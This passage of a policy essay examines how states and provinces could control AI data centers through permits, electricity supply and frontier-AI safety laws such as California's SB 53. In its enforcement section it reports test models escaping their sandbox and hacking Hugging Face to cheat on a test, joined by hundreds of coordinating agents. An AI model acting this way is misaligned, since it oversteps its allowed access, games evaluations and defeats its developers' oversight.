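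These rights have limits. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the US Supreme Court let Los Angeles shut down an existing brickyard whose smoke and dust bothered the neighbors, even though the ban destroyed most of the land's value. A state can thus impose new health and safety rules on a running data center. Owners might sue under the Takings Clause, which requires compensation when a government takes private property, or under the Contract Clause, which limits state interference with existing contracts. Geltzer thinks they would probably need extraordinary facts to win, such as an outright ban on existing data centers. But a state that wanted to stop the machines would need such a ban. If an owner won a takings case, the state would normally have to pay compensation but not let the data center reopen. Epoch AI's $36 billion estimate for Colossus 2 includes chips that the owner could move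 or sell, but compensation for the rest would still be expensive.

### How permits do on the four tests

Before construction, a land-use permit is a strong form of state consent because the law requires it, a refusal keeps the site from opening, and officials don't have to decide in a hurry. But the permit approves only a building. Once the site opens, the company can move its chips from one kind of work to another without further approval, so the state can't consent to or refuse a particular use.

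Withdrawing a permit is possible but slow. If a county finds that a data center has broken a condition of its special-use permit, an official notifies the operator, gives it time to fix the problem, and orders it to stop operating if it doesn't. The operator can then appeal to the zoning board. In many states, under rules based on a 1920s model law from the US Commerce Department, the appeal suspends the order unless the official certifies that waiting would put life or property in imminent danger. The data center can keep running while the order is suspended, and the operator can go to court if the board rules against it.

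Officials can act faster in an emergency. The model building code that most states have adopted in some form lets them cut off utilities to a building that is an immediate hazard. That would stop a data center within hours, but an official who used it against a surveillance program would have to claim a danger that didn't exist, and a judge could order the power back on within days. Officials can also intervene less conspicuously when a permit expires. State agencies usually issue the main federal air permits for large polluters, which last no more than five years. But an operator who applies for renewal on time can normally keep running under the old permit until the agency decides, so the agency can't stop the site by delaying its decision.

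The federal government has not yet tried to override state and local permits broadly. President Trump's July 2025 order to speed up data centers streamlines federal reviews but doesn't displace state permitting, zoning or utility rules, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. His December 2025 order on state AI laws also exempted data-center laws from the federal legislation it proposed. However, a president can avoid most local permits by building on federal land, and some opponents of data centers expect a more direct attempt to override state and local rules. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to clarify that presidents can't use emergency powers to set aside state and local zoning and permitting laws.

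Land-use permits are clearly independent of national control because state and local officials issue them. Overall, they let a state allow or block future construction but give it very little control over compute that already exists.

### Could a permit forbid military work?

A state or county might try to fix this by writing a limit on use into the permit. While it still had the power to refuse, it could make the developer accept a ban on military work or on mass surveillance at the site.

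Zoning law makes it difficult to use land-use permits to control what a data center computes. New York's highest court held in *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988) that a zoning board may set conditions to protect the neighborhood from a use of land, but may not regulate the details of how a business operates. Under that rule, a board could limit noise from cooling fans but almost certainly couldn't limit what the chips compute, because the neighbors get the same heat and noise whatever the work. A state legislature could get around the rule by passing a separate law on data-center use, but that law would face a harder problem under the federal Constitution.

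Two older disputes over military work suggest which local bans courts might uphold. In the 1980s, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little was testing nerve agents for the Defense Department at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city banned the testing and storage of five chemical-warfare agents, and the state's highest court upheld the ban in 1985, even though the ban stopped work under a federal contract. In 1988, voters in Oakland, California, passed a wider measure that barred work on nuclear weapons in the city. The federal government sued, and a federal judge struck the measure down in 1990.

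Cambridge's rule was meant to protect people near the laboratory from a leak and applied to anyone who handled the chemicals, whereas Oakland objected to the purpose of the weapons. A ban on military computing would be much closer to Oakland's rule, and it would also raise an intergovernmental immunity problem because it singled out work for the federal government. A condition that no customer, public or private, may search people's communications in bulk without a warrant would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge because it treats all customers alike, though a court might still find that it obstructs a federal operation.

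Even a lawful condition would be hard to enforce. A building inspector can't see what a model is doing, so the permit would have to require records of customers and computing jobs, and an auditor able to read them. At a site like Colossus 2, where the owner rents capacity to other companies, the owner would also have to write the limit into its leases. If the work were classified, federal secrecy law could forbid anyone at the site to discuss it with the county, which would probably learn of a breach only from a leak. The county would then have to go through a slow process of notice, hearing and appeal, and its strongest penalty would be to revoke the whole building's permit.

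A contract might work better than a permit condition. Developers already sign community benefit agreements, which promise a locality things like road improvements or direct payments, and Hochul's order directed the state's economic development agency to write guidance on negotiating them. A developer could also use such an agreement to promise not to host certain kinds of work and to let an independent auditor check. Because the developer had agreed to the limit, it would have a harder time arguing later that the town had no power to impose it, although the federal government could still object. Few developers would volunteer for this, so a town's best chance of getting such a clause is before a rezoning vote, when the developer still needs its approval.

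## Control of electricity supply

A data center needs electricity for as long as it runs, so a government that controls the supply could stop its computers years after granting the land-use permit. In the United States, federal and state regulators divide that control, and companies can get power in ways that avoid one or both.

### The line in the Federal Power Act

States regulated electric companies largely on their own until the 1920s. In *Public Utilities Commission v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Co.* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price at which a local company sold power to a utility in Massachusetts. Congress responded with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to buyers who resell the power) under federal regulators, now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). States govern retail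 sales, local distribution lines and the siting of power plants. The president appoints FERC's five members with the Senate's consent.

A large data center falls on both sides of this line. It is a retail customer because it uses the power itself, but it draws so much that it usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system. The developer asks a utility for service on state-approved terms, and the utility arranges transmission for the developer. Engineers then study whether the grid can carry the extra demand and what new equipment it needs.

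FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) claims exclusive federal authority over the study of whether the grid has room for a new data center, and over the transmission rates that pay for the grid equipment. It leaves states to decide the terms of retail sales to large customers, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the data center. A state can therefore refuse retail service to a new data center even if the federal study finds that the grid has room for it.

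The three largest US sites are under three different arrangements.

| Site | Who oversees retail service | Who runs the grid | Who oversees the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Indiana's utility commission | PJM, a regional grid operator | FERC |
| Abilene, Texas | Public Utility Commission of Texas | ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | Mainly the same Texas commission |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | TVA | TVA's board, which the president appoints |

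Texas has the most control over its electricity supply, and Tennessee has the least. Most of Texas has its own grid, with few links to the rest of the country. Power sold wholesale within that grid doesn't count as interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act, so Texas regulates both wholesale and retail sales.

### Washington's attempt to move the line

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take jurisdiction over the connection of large loads to the transmission system. The proposal covered facilities of 20 megawatts or more and would have charged them for all the grid upgrades they required, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

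*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) sets out the department's legal case. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the grid, and the department argued that connecting a large customer is much the same. It added that these connections affect wholesale rates, that the customers are asking for a transmission service FERC already governs, and that states would keep their authority over retail sales and siting. State regulators objected. If FERC had agreed, states probably could no longer have held up a data center through its grid connection, though they could still have done so through their authority over retail sales.

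On June 18, 2026, FERC took a narrower course and sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, which together serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Each operator had to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts for customers connecting above 69 kilovolts, and a limit of 60 to 90 days on connection studies. The operators had 30 days to report on whether they would have enough generation, 45 days to request a pause of up to 90 days, and 60 days to answer the orders.

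FERC's orders "stop short" of what the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). White & Case report that FERC expressly declined to assert new jurisdiction over large-load connections. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped this would ease the states' concerns, but Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use the full extent of its transmission authority "if our hand is forced". He also said that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). FERC left the Energy Department's original proposal open, so it can return to the question without starting again.

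FERC's next major decision favored the states. On August 13, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, filed a plan to cut power to some data centers before other customers when supplies ran short. From June 2027, the cuts would have applied to data centers of 50 megawatts or more that arrive without new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In its order, FERC objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). FERC accepted only the 50-megawatt definition and a registry of large loads.

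FERC's decision largely left states to decide which data centers lose power in a shortage, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. RTO Insider reported that FERC had also denied a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor sought to establish PJM's authority to turn away large loads.

Five grid operators filed broader reforms in November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These filings mostly concern how data centers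 get connected, so they matter less to a state that wants to disconnect one.

### Who can turn off the power

A large data center usually receives its power through a substation with circuit breakers, which a utility or grid operator can often open from a control room. FERC's June order would make this capability standard in PJM. In the order, FERC questions whether PJM's rules are reasonable without equipment that lets the operator disconnect large loads remotely, at the customer's expense, when the grid's reliability requires it. PJM would control this equipment under federal rules, and the order doesn't give state officials any way to operate it.

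Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025. Its mandatory shutoff rules apply to loads of 75 megawatts or more that connect to the ERCOT grid from January 2026. According to Utility Dive, these loads must have shutoff equipment before they connect, and utilities may disconnect them during "firm load shed", when the operator has to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. OpenAI's Abilene site was already partly running in 2025, so the rules may reach only its later connections.

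As a milder step, the law lets ERCOT tell the utility to make a large customer either run its backup generators or reduce its demand, once ERCOT has used its market services except those that steady the grid's frequency, according to the text the Texas Legislature enacted. COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy summary, states that these generators must be able to serve at least half of the site's demand and cannot export power to the grid. A data center that runs its generators can keep computing. Texas also has a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

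Outside these emergency rules, several officials and companies could try to cut the power:

| Who | Usual grounds | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Danger to the grid | Minutes |
| Utility | Nonpayment, unsafe equipment, or breach of the service terms | Immediately for danger; otherwise days or weeks |
| State utility commission | Enforcing or changing the terms of retail service | Usually months |
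| Governor | A shortage or disaster, under state emergency law | Hours or days |

None of these grounds covers what a customer computes. A utility that cut off a data center because a state official disliked its work would normally be breaking its duty to serve customers on equal terms. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a case about a city-owned utility, the US Supreme Court held that customers whom state law protects from arbitrary disconnection have a constitutionally protected property interest in their service. A public utility must therefore give them notice and a chance to object before cutting them off for a disputed bill. A state that ordered a private utility to disconnect someone would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

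A governor could instead claim that the grid was short of power. Courts give states some discretion over electricity supply. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons, although only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. But grid operators publish supply and demand figures throughout the day, so a judge could quickly tell if the shortage was invented.

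A state legislature could openly write a new rule that makes electricity service depend on how a data center is used. For example, it could require every data center above 75 megawatts to certify each year that nobody uses it for warrantless mass surveillance, and order utilities to stop serving any site that failed to certify. The state's consent would then expire unless renewed, unlike the consent given in a building permit. But the law would face the same constitutional challenges and enforcement problems as a permit condition limiting use.

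Texas has come closest to using grid access for purposes other than reliability. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect and warned that projects could be denied access if they did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The state's utility commission and ERCOT had asked for more authority over data centers in July (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*).

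But the threat applied to projects that had not yet connected, and Texas has been accommodating in other ways. In September, its utility commission dropped a proposed nonrefundable connection fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

Even a lawful shutoff might not stop the computers immediately. If each of the 720 Tesla Megapacks at xAI's Memphis hub stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, which is typical of a recent model, together they hold about 2,800 megawatt-hours. That would run Colossus 2's 946 megawatts of computing hardware for about three hours, if the batteries could discharge fast enough and supplied nothing else. Diesel generators can run much longer if the operator keeps getting fuel.

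Suddenly cutting power to a large data center can endanger other customers' supply. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, and grid operators had to act to keep voltages from rising too high. An official who wanted to disconnect a gigawatt site safely would need the grid operator's cooperation, and in most of the country the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates that operator.

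### Power plants behind the fence

A data center can reduce the state's control over its electricity by generating its own. If it owns the turbines and has no grid connection, the state has no retail sale or electric utility to regulate. The state's main remaining power is usually over the air permit, although a large power plant may also need state approval for its location. The state also regulates any local utility that supplies the gas. If the gas comes directly from an interstate pipeline, FERC regulates the pipeline.

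States that issue air permits under the Clean Air Act must follow federal minimum standards but can set stricter ones. A developer generally needs a permit before building a gas plant and, if the plant is large enough, another to operate it. The regulator can seek fines or a shutdown if the plant violates a permit. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to supervise this system. The EPA can object to a state's operating permit and can take over a failing state program, though that process can last up to two years.

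State and local authority over electricity supply matters little when regulators don't want to use it, as happened near Memphis. xAI began running gas turbines at its first Memphis site in 2024, but the county health department didn't approve a permit for any of them until July 2025, when it approved one covering 15. Mississippi let the trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven run for up to a year under a permit exemption. Residents, environmental lawyers and the NAACP raised most of the objections in both places.

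The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters, which is how the NAACP brought the Southaven case after Mississippi had accepted the turbines. A court can therefore stop a plant that the state would rather leave alone. But it can do so only if the plant is polluting unlawfully, not because the data center is helping a president spy on opponents. If the company installs cleaner equipment and gets the right permit, the court no longer has grounds for a shutdown.

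A developer can also build beside an existing power plant and take electricity directly from it, which is called co-location. In PJM, FERC decided in December 2025 that it has exclusive authority over the generator's connection to the interstate grid, and it rejected arguments that states had authority over parts of these deals, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* notes that states keep some authority over these arrangements, including who may sell power to the data center. In a state where only the local utility may sell at retail, such as Indiana, the owner of a nuclear plant generally can't sell power directly to a neighboring data center without the state's permission.

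FERC also required PJM to create new services for co-located sites that still need the grid. One lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power below its full demand, and another supplies power only when the grid has spare capacity. A third provides interim service until grid upgrades are finished (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). All three make the customer less dependent on its utility, but the federal government still sets the terms of transmission.

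Texas regulates the co-location of data centers with power generation. According to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026), the state approved an AI data center beside a wind farm in July 2026 on condition that the site could rapidly reduce its demand in a grid emergency, and this condition could become a model for others. Wind alone cannot run a data center continuously, so such a site also needs the grid or another source of generation. With its own gas or nuclear plant, it would be much less exposed to a state shutoff.

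### Emergency orders from the Energy Department

The federal government's fastest way to override a state's control of electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In wartime or an emergency, it lets the Energy Secretary order companies to connect facilities temporarily and to generate, deliver or transmit power. The emergency can come from a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, a sudden rise in demand, or "other causes". An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Companies can't be penalized for environmental violations that are necessary to obey the order.

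The Trump administration has used this section to keep power plants running against state plans. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay available. Michigan's regulators had accepted the plant's retirement as part of its owner's long-term plan. The order had cost about $80 million by the end of September, and the department renewed it repeatedly. In December, the department issued similar orders for a coal plant in Centralia, Washington, which state law required to stop burning coal by the end of that year, and for a broken unit in Craig, Colorado, that needed repairs before it could comply.

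Michigan and other states challenged the Campbell orders in court. *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978) supported their case. In that decision, the federal appeals court in Washington said that section 202(c) is for temporary emergencies in which demand exceeds supply, not for situations in which there is enough power but it comes from an unpopular fuel. That reading would make it hard to justify keeping a plant open for years because demand might grow. It would be less help to a state that had cut off a large data center, because the secretary could point to a real and sudden loss of supply.

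The department has also applied the section to data centers. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, it authorized ERCOT to call on data centers' backup generators before cutting off households. The order overlapped with authority Texas had just given ERCOT, and it showed that having a separate grid does not protect the state from federal emergency orders.

If a state ordered a utility to disconnect a site that the Pentagon was using, the energy secretary could declare an emergency and order the utility to restore power, perhaps the same day. The state would argue that Congress didn't intend a state's own decision to count as an emergency, and it might be right. But it would normally have to ask the Energy Department to reconsider before going to an appeals court, and the department would have 30 days to answer. Meanwhile, the utility would have a federal order that appeared valid and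 overrode the state's.

If a state revoked the air permit for the on-site turbines at Southaven, for example, the secretary could try to use the same tool to keep them running and protect their owner from environmental penalties. Such an order would be harder to defend than one for a coal plant, because a private plant serving one customer does little for the public grid. But shutting the turbines down could push hundreds of megawatts of demand onto TVA, and the department could then argue that there was a shortage.

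A state's power over electricity can therefore delay an urgent operation for hours or perhaps days, but it is unlikely to stop a determined executive from carrying out a lasting one. FERC has a weaker override. In 1992, Congress barred it from ordering a utility to carry another company's power directly to a retail customer, so FERC can't simply arrange a new supplier for a data center whose state has refused it service.

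### Canada's provincial utilities

Canadian provinces have more control over electricity supply than American states do. Since 1982, section 92A of the constitution has given them exclusive power to legislate on the management of sites and facilities that generate electricity, and most own their largest utility. A provincial cabinet can therefore act as both lawmaker and owner, while most American governors have to work through an investor-owned company and a regulatory commission.

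| Province | Who owns the main utilities | How it limits power for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Québec | The province, through Hydro-Québec | The government must authorize any new load of 5 megawatts or more |
| British Columbia | The province, through BC Hydro | Developers compete for 300 megawatts for AI and 100 for other data centers every two years |
| Alberta | Private companies and cities | An initial limit of 1,200 megawatts on new large loads, with priority afterward for those that bring their own generation |

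Until 2023, Hydro-Québec had to serve most customers who requested up to 50 megawatts. The province then reduced that limit to 5 megawatts and had the energy minister choose among larger projects, based on the grid's capacity and the projects' economic and environmental effects. A frontier data center therefore needs political approval to connect in Québec, even if engineers find that the grid can supply it.

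British Columbia allocates electricity to computing projects partly according to their purpose. It has separate allotments for AI and for other data centers, and in 2025 it legislated to make permanent its ban on connecting new cryptocurrency miners. Conifex Timber, a forestry company that wanted to supply power to miners, had challenged an earlier, temporary ban. The province's Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2024, holding that the government could treat miners differently because they used a great deal of electricity and created few jobs.

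This is the clearest case in either country of a government refusing electricity because of the kind of computing it would power. Still, refusing power to a kind of computing is very different from supervising particular jobs. Outsiders can recognize a warehouse full of mining machines, but they can't tell what AI chips are doing. The ban also applied only to new connections, so the court didn't have to decide whether the province could cut off an existing customer because of what it was computing.

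Alberta has less direct control because private companies and cities own most of its utilities. In 2025 its grid operator, a nonprofit created by provincial law, set an initial limit on grid power for large data centers after developers had asked for more than ten times that amount. The province charges a levy on computer equipment at grid-connected data centers of 75 megawatts or more and encourages developers to build their own power plants. This protects other customers from shortages, but data centers with their own plants would also be the hardest for Alberta to switch off later.

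In some provinces, the rationing is tight enough to prevent them from hosting much frontier compute, so, like a construction ban, it leaves them with little to withhold. British Columbia's two-year allotment for AI is less than a third of what Colossus 2's computing hardware draws. Alberta's initial limit would have room for one site of that size and little else.

A Canadian province could disconnect an existing data center more easily than an American state could. Canada's constitution has no equivalent of the US Takings Clause, so a provincial legislature can end a company's contract without compensation if the statute is clear enough. This would frighten investors and normally require a new law, though a majority government can pass one quickly.

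The federal government could still respond, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting provincial one, and section 92(10)(c) of the constitution lets Parliament take over a local facility by declaring it to be "for the general Advantage of Canada". Parliament has used this power mostly for railways, but also for nuclear plants, and has rarely made new declarations in recent decades. Such a declaration for a data center or its power plant would cause a serious political fight, but it would need only an ordinary act of Parliament. The Building Canada Act of 2025 is less of a threat to the provinces, because it speeds up federal approvals for major projects and leaves provincial permits in place.

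The Emergencies Act is faster because the federal cabinet can declare an emergency that takes effect immediately, although it must consult the provinces and put the declaration before Parliament within seven sitting days. In an international emergency, the act lets the cabinet control specified industries and services, which could include electricity and data centers. Courts can review a declaration afterward. The Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in using the act against trucker protests, but only in January 2024, nearly two years after that emergency ended.

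## State laws on frontier-AI safety

Permits and power lines give a state some control over a data center but almost no information about the work inside it. California, New York and Illinois have tried to get some of that information by enacting laws that require AI developers to disclose how they manage the worst risks from their models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws apply to companies rather than data centers, so they mainly give power to the states where developers are based.

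### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The act covers frontier developers, which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

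Much of the law depends on its narrow definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

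| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
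| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |

The safety framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, whether outsiders test it, and how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) from theft. The state doesn't decide what the framework should say about each subject. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But once a large developer publishes a framework, breaking it violates state law.

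*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of law as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about the risks, so the law lets them choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the results, and leaves the government to check them.

Much of this evidence never becomes public. Developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which provides instructions for submitting them confidentially. Both are exempt from public-records requests, but starting in 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymized totals. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

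SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the authority to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it. If a company retaliates, a court can order it to stop, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

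A large developer that breaks the disclosure rules or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation equals what Anthropic pays SpaceX for about 35 minutes of computing capacity.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed negotiated amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad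 obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, drops that prohibition and closely follows California's law.

Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three in June 2026. The bill had become law by October.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
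| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audits required | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developers must file ownership details | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's filing requirement looks most like a license. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the program's running costs. Because the rule covers operating a model, it could apply to a data center in New York as well as a company based there. The statement expires after two years, much like the chip licenses that Petrie and colleagues propose.

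The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no grounds to reject a complete one. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A later legislature could turn the filing requirement into a license by adding grounds for refusal and a penalty large enough to matter to a large company.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. Whether a company has violated the law can depend on how it worded its own framework.

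A more serious case came in late July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on a test (Fortune, 2026). Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board the models were using to coordinate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

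At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold.

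The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An attack in which hundreds of agents coordinated outside their test environment might qualify, depending on whether they deceived OpenAI or bypassed its controls without deception. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that it "seems far from clear" whether the attack triggered reporting under any of the three state laws.

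The hack was SB 53's most important test so far, and California knew only what OpenAI chose to reveal. The public learned of the hack from disclosures by OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

### What these laws let a state stop

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state halt the training or use of a model. A developer must describe how it reviews risks before releasing a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. Officials receive reports after an incident or alongside a release, and have no power to approve or refuse the release. SB 53 provides for court orders only to protect employees from retaliation.

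California came closer to such a power in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and let the attorney general seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the current law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals had included a "kill switch" and third-party audits.

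An attorney general might still get an injunction under older laws. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and New York has a similar law for repeated illegal conduct. Both states' AI acts leave existing remedies in place. If a developer's framework promised to withhold any model that could help build a biological weapon, and the developer released one anyway, a judge might order the developer to keep its promise. But the developer could avoid this by changing the promise first, since it only has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a draft federal bill would displace the AI acts for three years but expressly let state attorneys general seek injunctions.

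### The exception for the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The RAISE Act has the same exclusion. If the Pentagon lawfully uses a model to plan a strike that kills hundreds of people, the developer has no duty under either law to assess or report that risk.

SB 53 still formally covers unlawful federal activity. But the developer will be the first to decide what is lawful, probably with a memo from government lawyers, and a court might disagree a year later. The law also protects developers from liability for a false statement about risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

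Even without the exclusion, these laws would miss most of what a president might do with AI to stay in power. If an agency used a model to read the messages of 30 million people and pick out 10,000 critics for arrest, its actions could be flagrantly illegal. But they would not be a catastrophic risk under either law, because they caused no deaths or property loss. A violent seizure of power could pass the 50-person threshold. But if officers supervised the AI as it chose targets, the attack would not be "without meaningful human oversight", and a model that followed its user's instructions would not have escaped the user's control.

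SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and this exception could matter more in practice. An agency that wanted to keep an incident from California could write a secrecy clause into its contract, without any new law from Congress. New York's act has no such exception, though a developer there could still argue that federal law overrides the state's reporting rules.

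The laws still place some obligations on a company that supplies the federal government. Giving a new model to an outside customer counts as deploying it, so a developer that builds one for a federal agency would probably have to publish a redacted report on it. The developer would also have to report any loss of control of a model that injured someone, even if a federal agency was lawfully using the model at the time, because that part of the definition of a reportable incident does not depend on catastrophic risk. California might therefore learn about a federal AI system that malfunctioned, but it would be much less likely to learn about one that worked as the president wanted.

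### Is the threshold too high?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might not treat some of the most capable models in the world as frontier models.

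Whether they do depends on how Anthropic counted. Both laws add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification. A developer that uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. If the developer then trains that model further with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model. If it instead starts a new model from scratch, the count restarts at zero.

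So Kaplan's statement puts a Claude model outside the laws only if Anthropic's total for that model includes all of this later training. The laws do not mention operations used for failed experiments or for generating training data with another model, so a company could argue for excluding them.

Under SB 53, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. But the framework, the release reports and the duty to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. At a frontier developer, its whistleblower rules cover dangers from general-purpose models of any size.

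California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions, but the legislature removed that provision, so only the legislature can act on the recommendation. Until it changes the definition, a developer with efficient enough algorithms could build a model suited to mass surveillance without having to report on it to California.

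### An engineer with an order

The best argument for these laws as a check on a president is that they can bring information to officials the president can't fire, such as the elected attorneys general of California and New York. An attorney general who learns of an abuse can publicize it, sue, or protect the employee who reported it, and any of these might make the abuse harder to continue.

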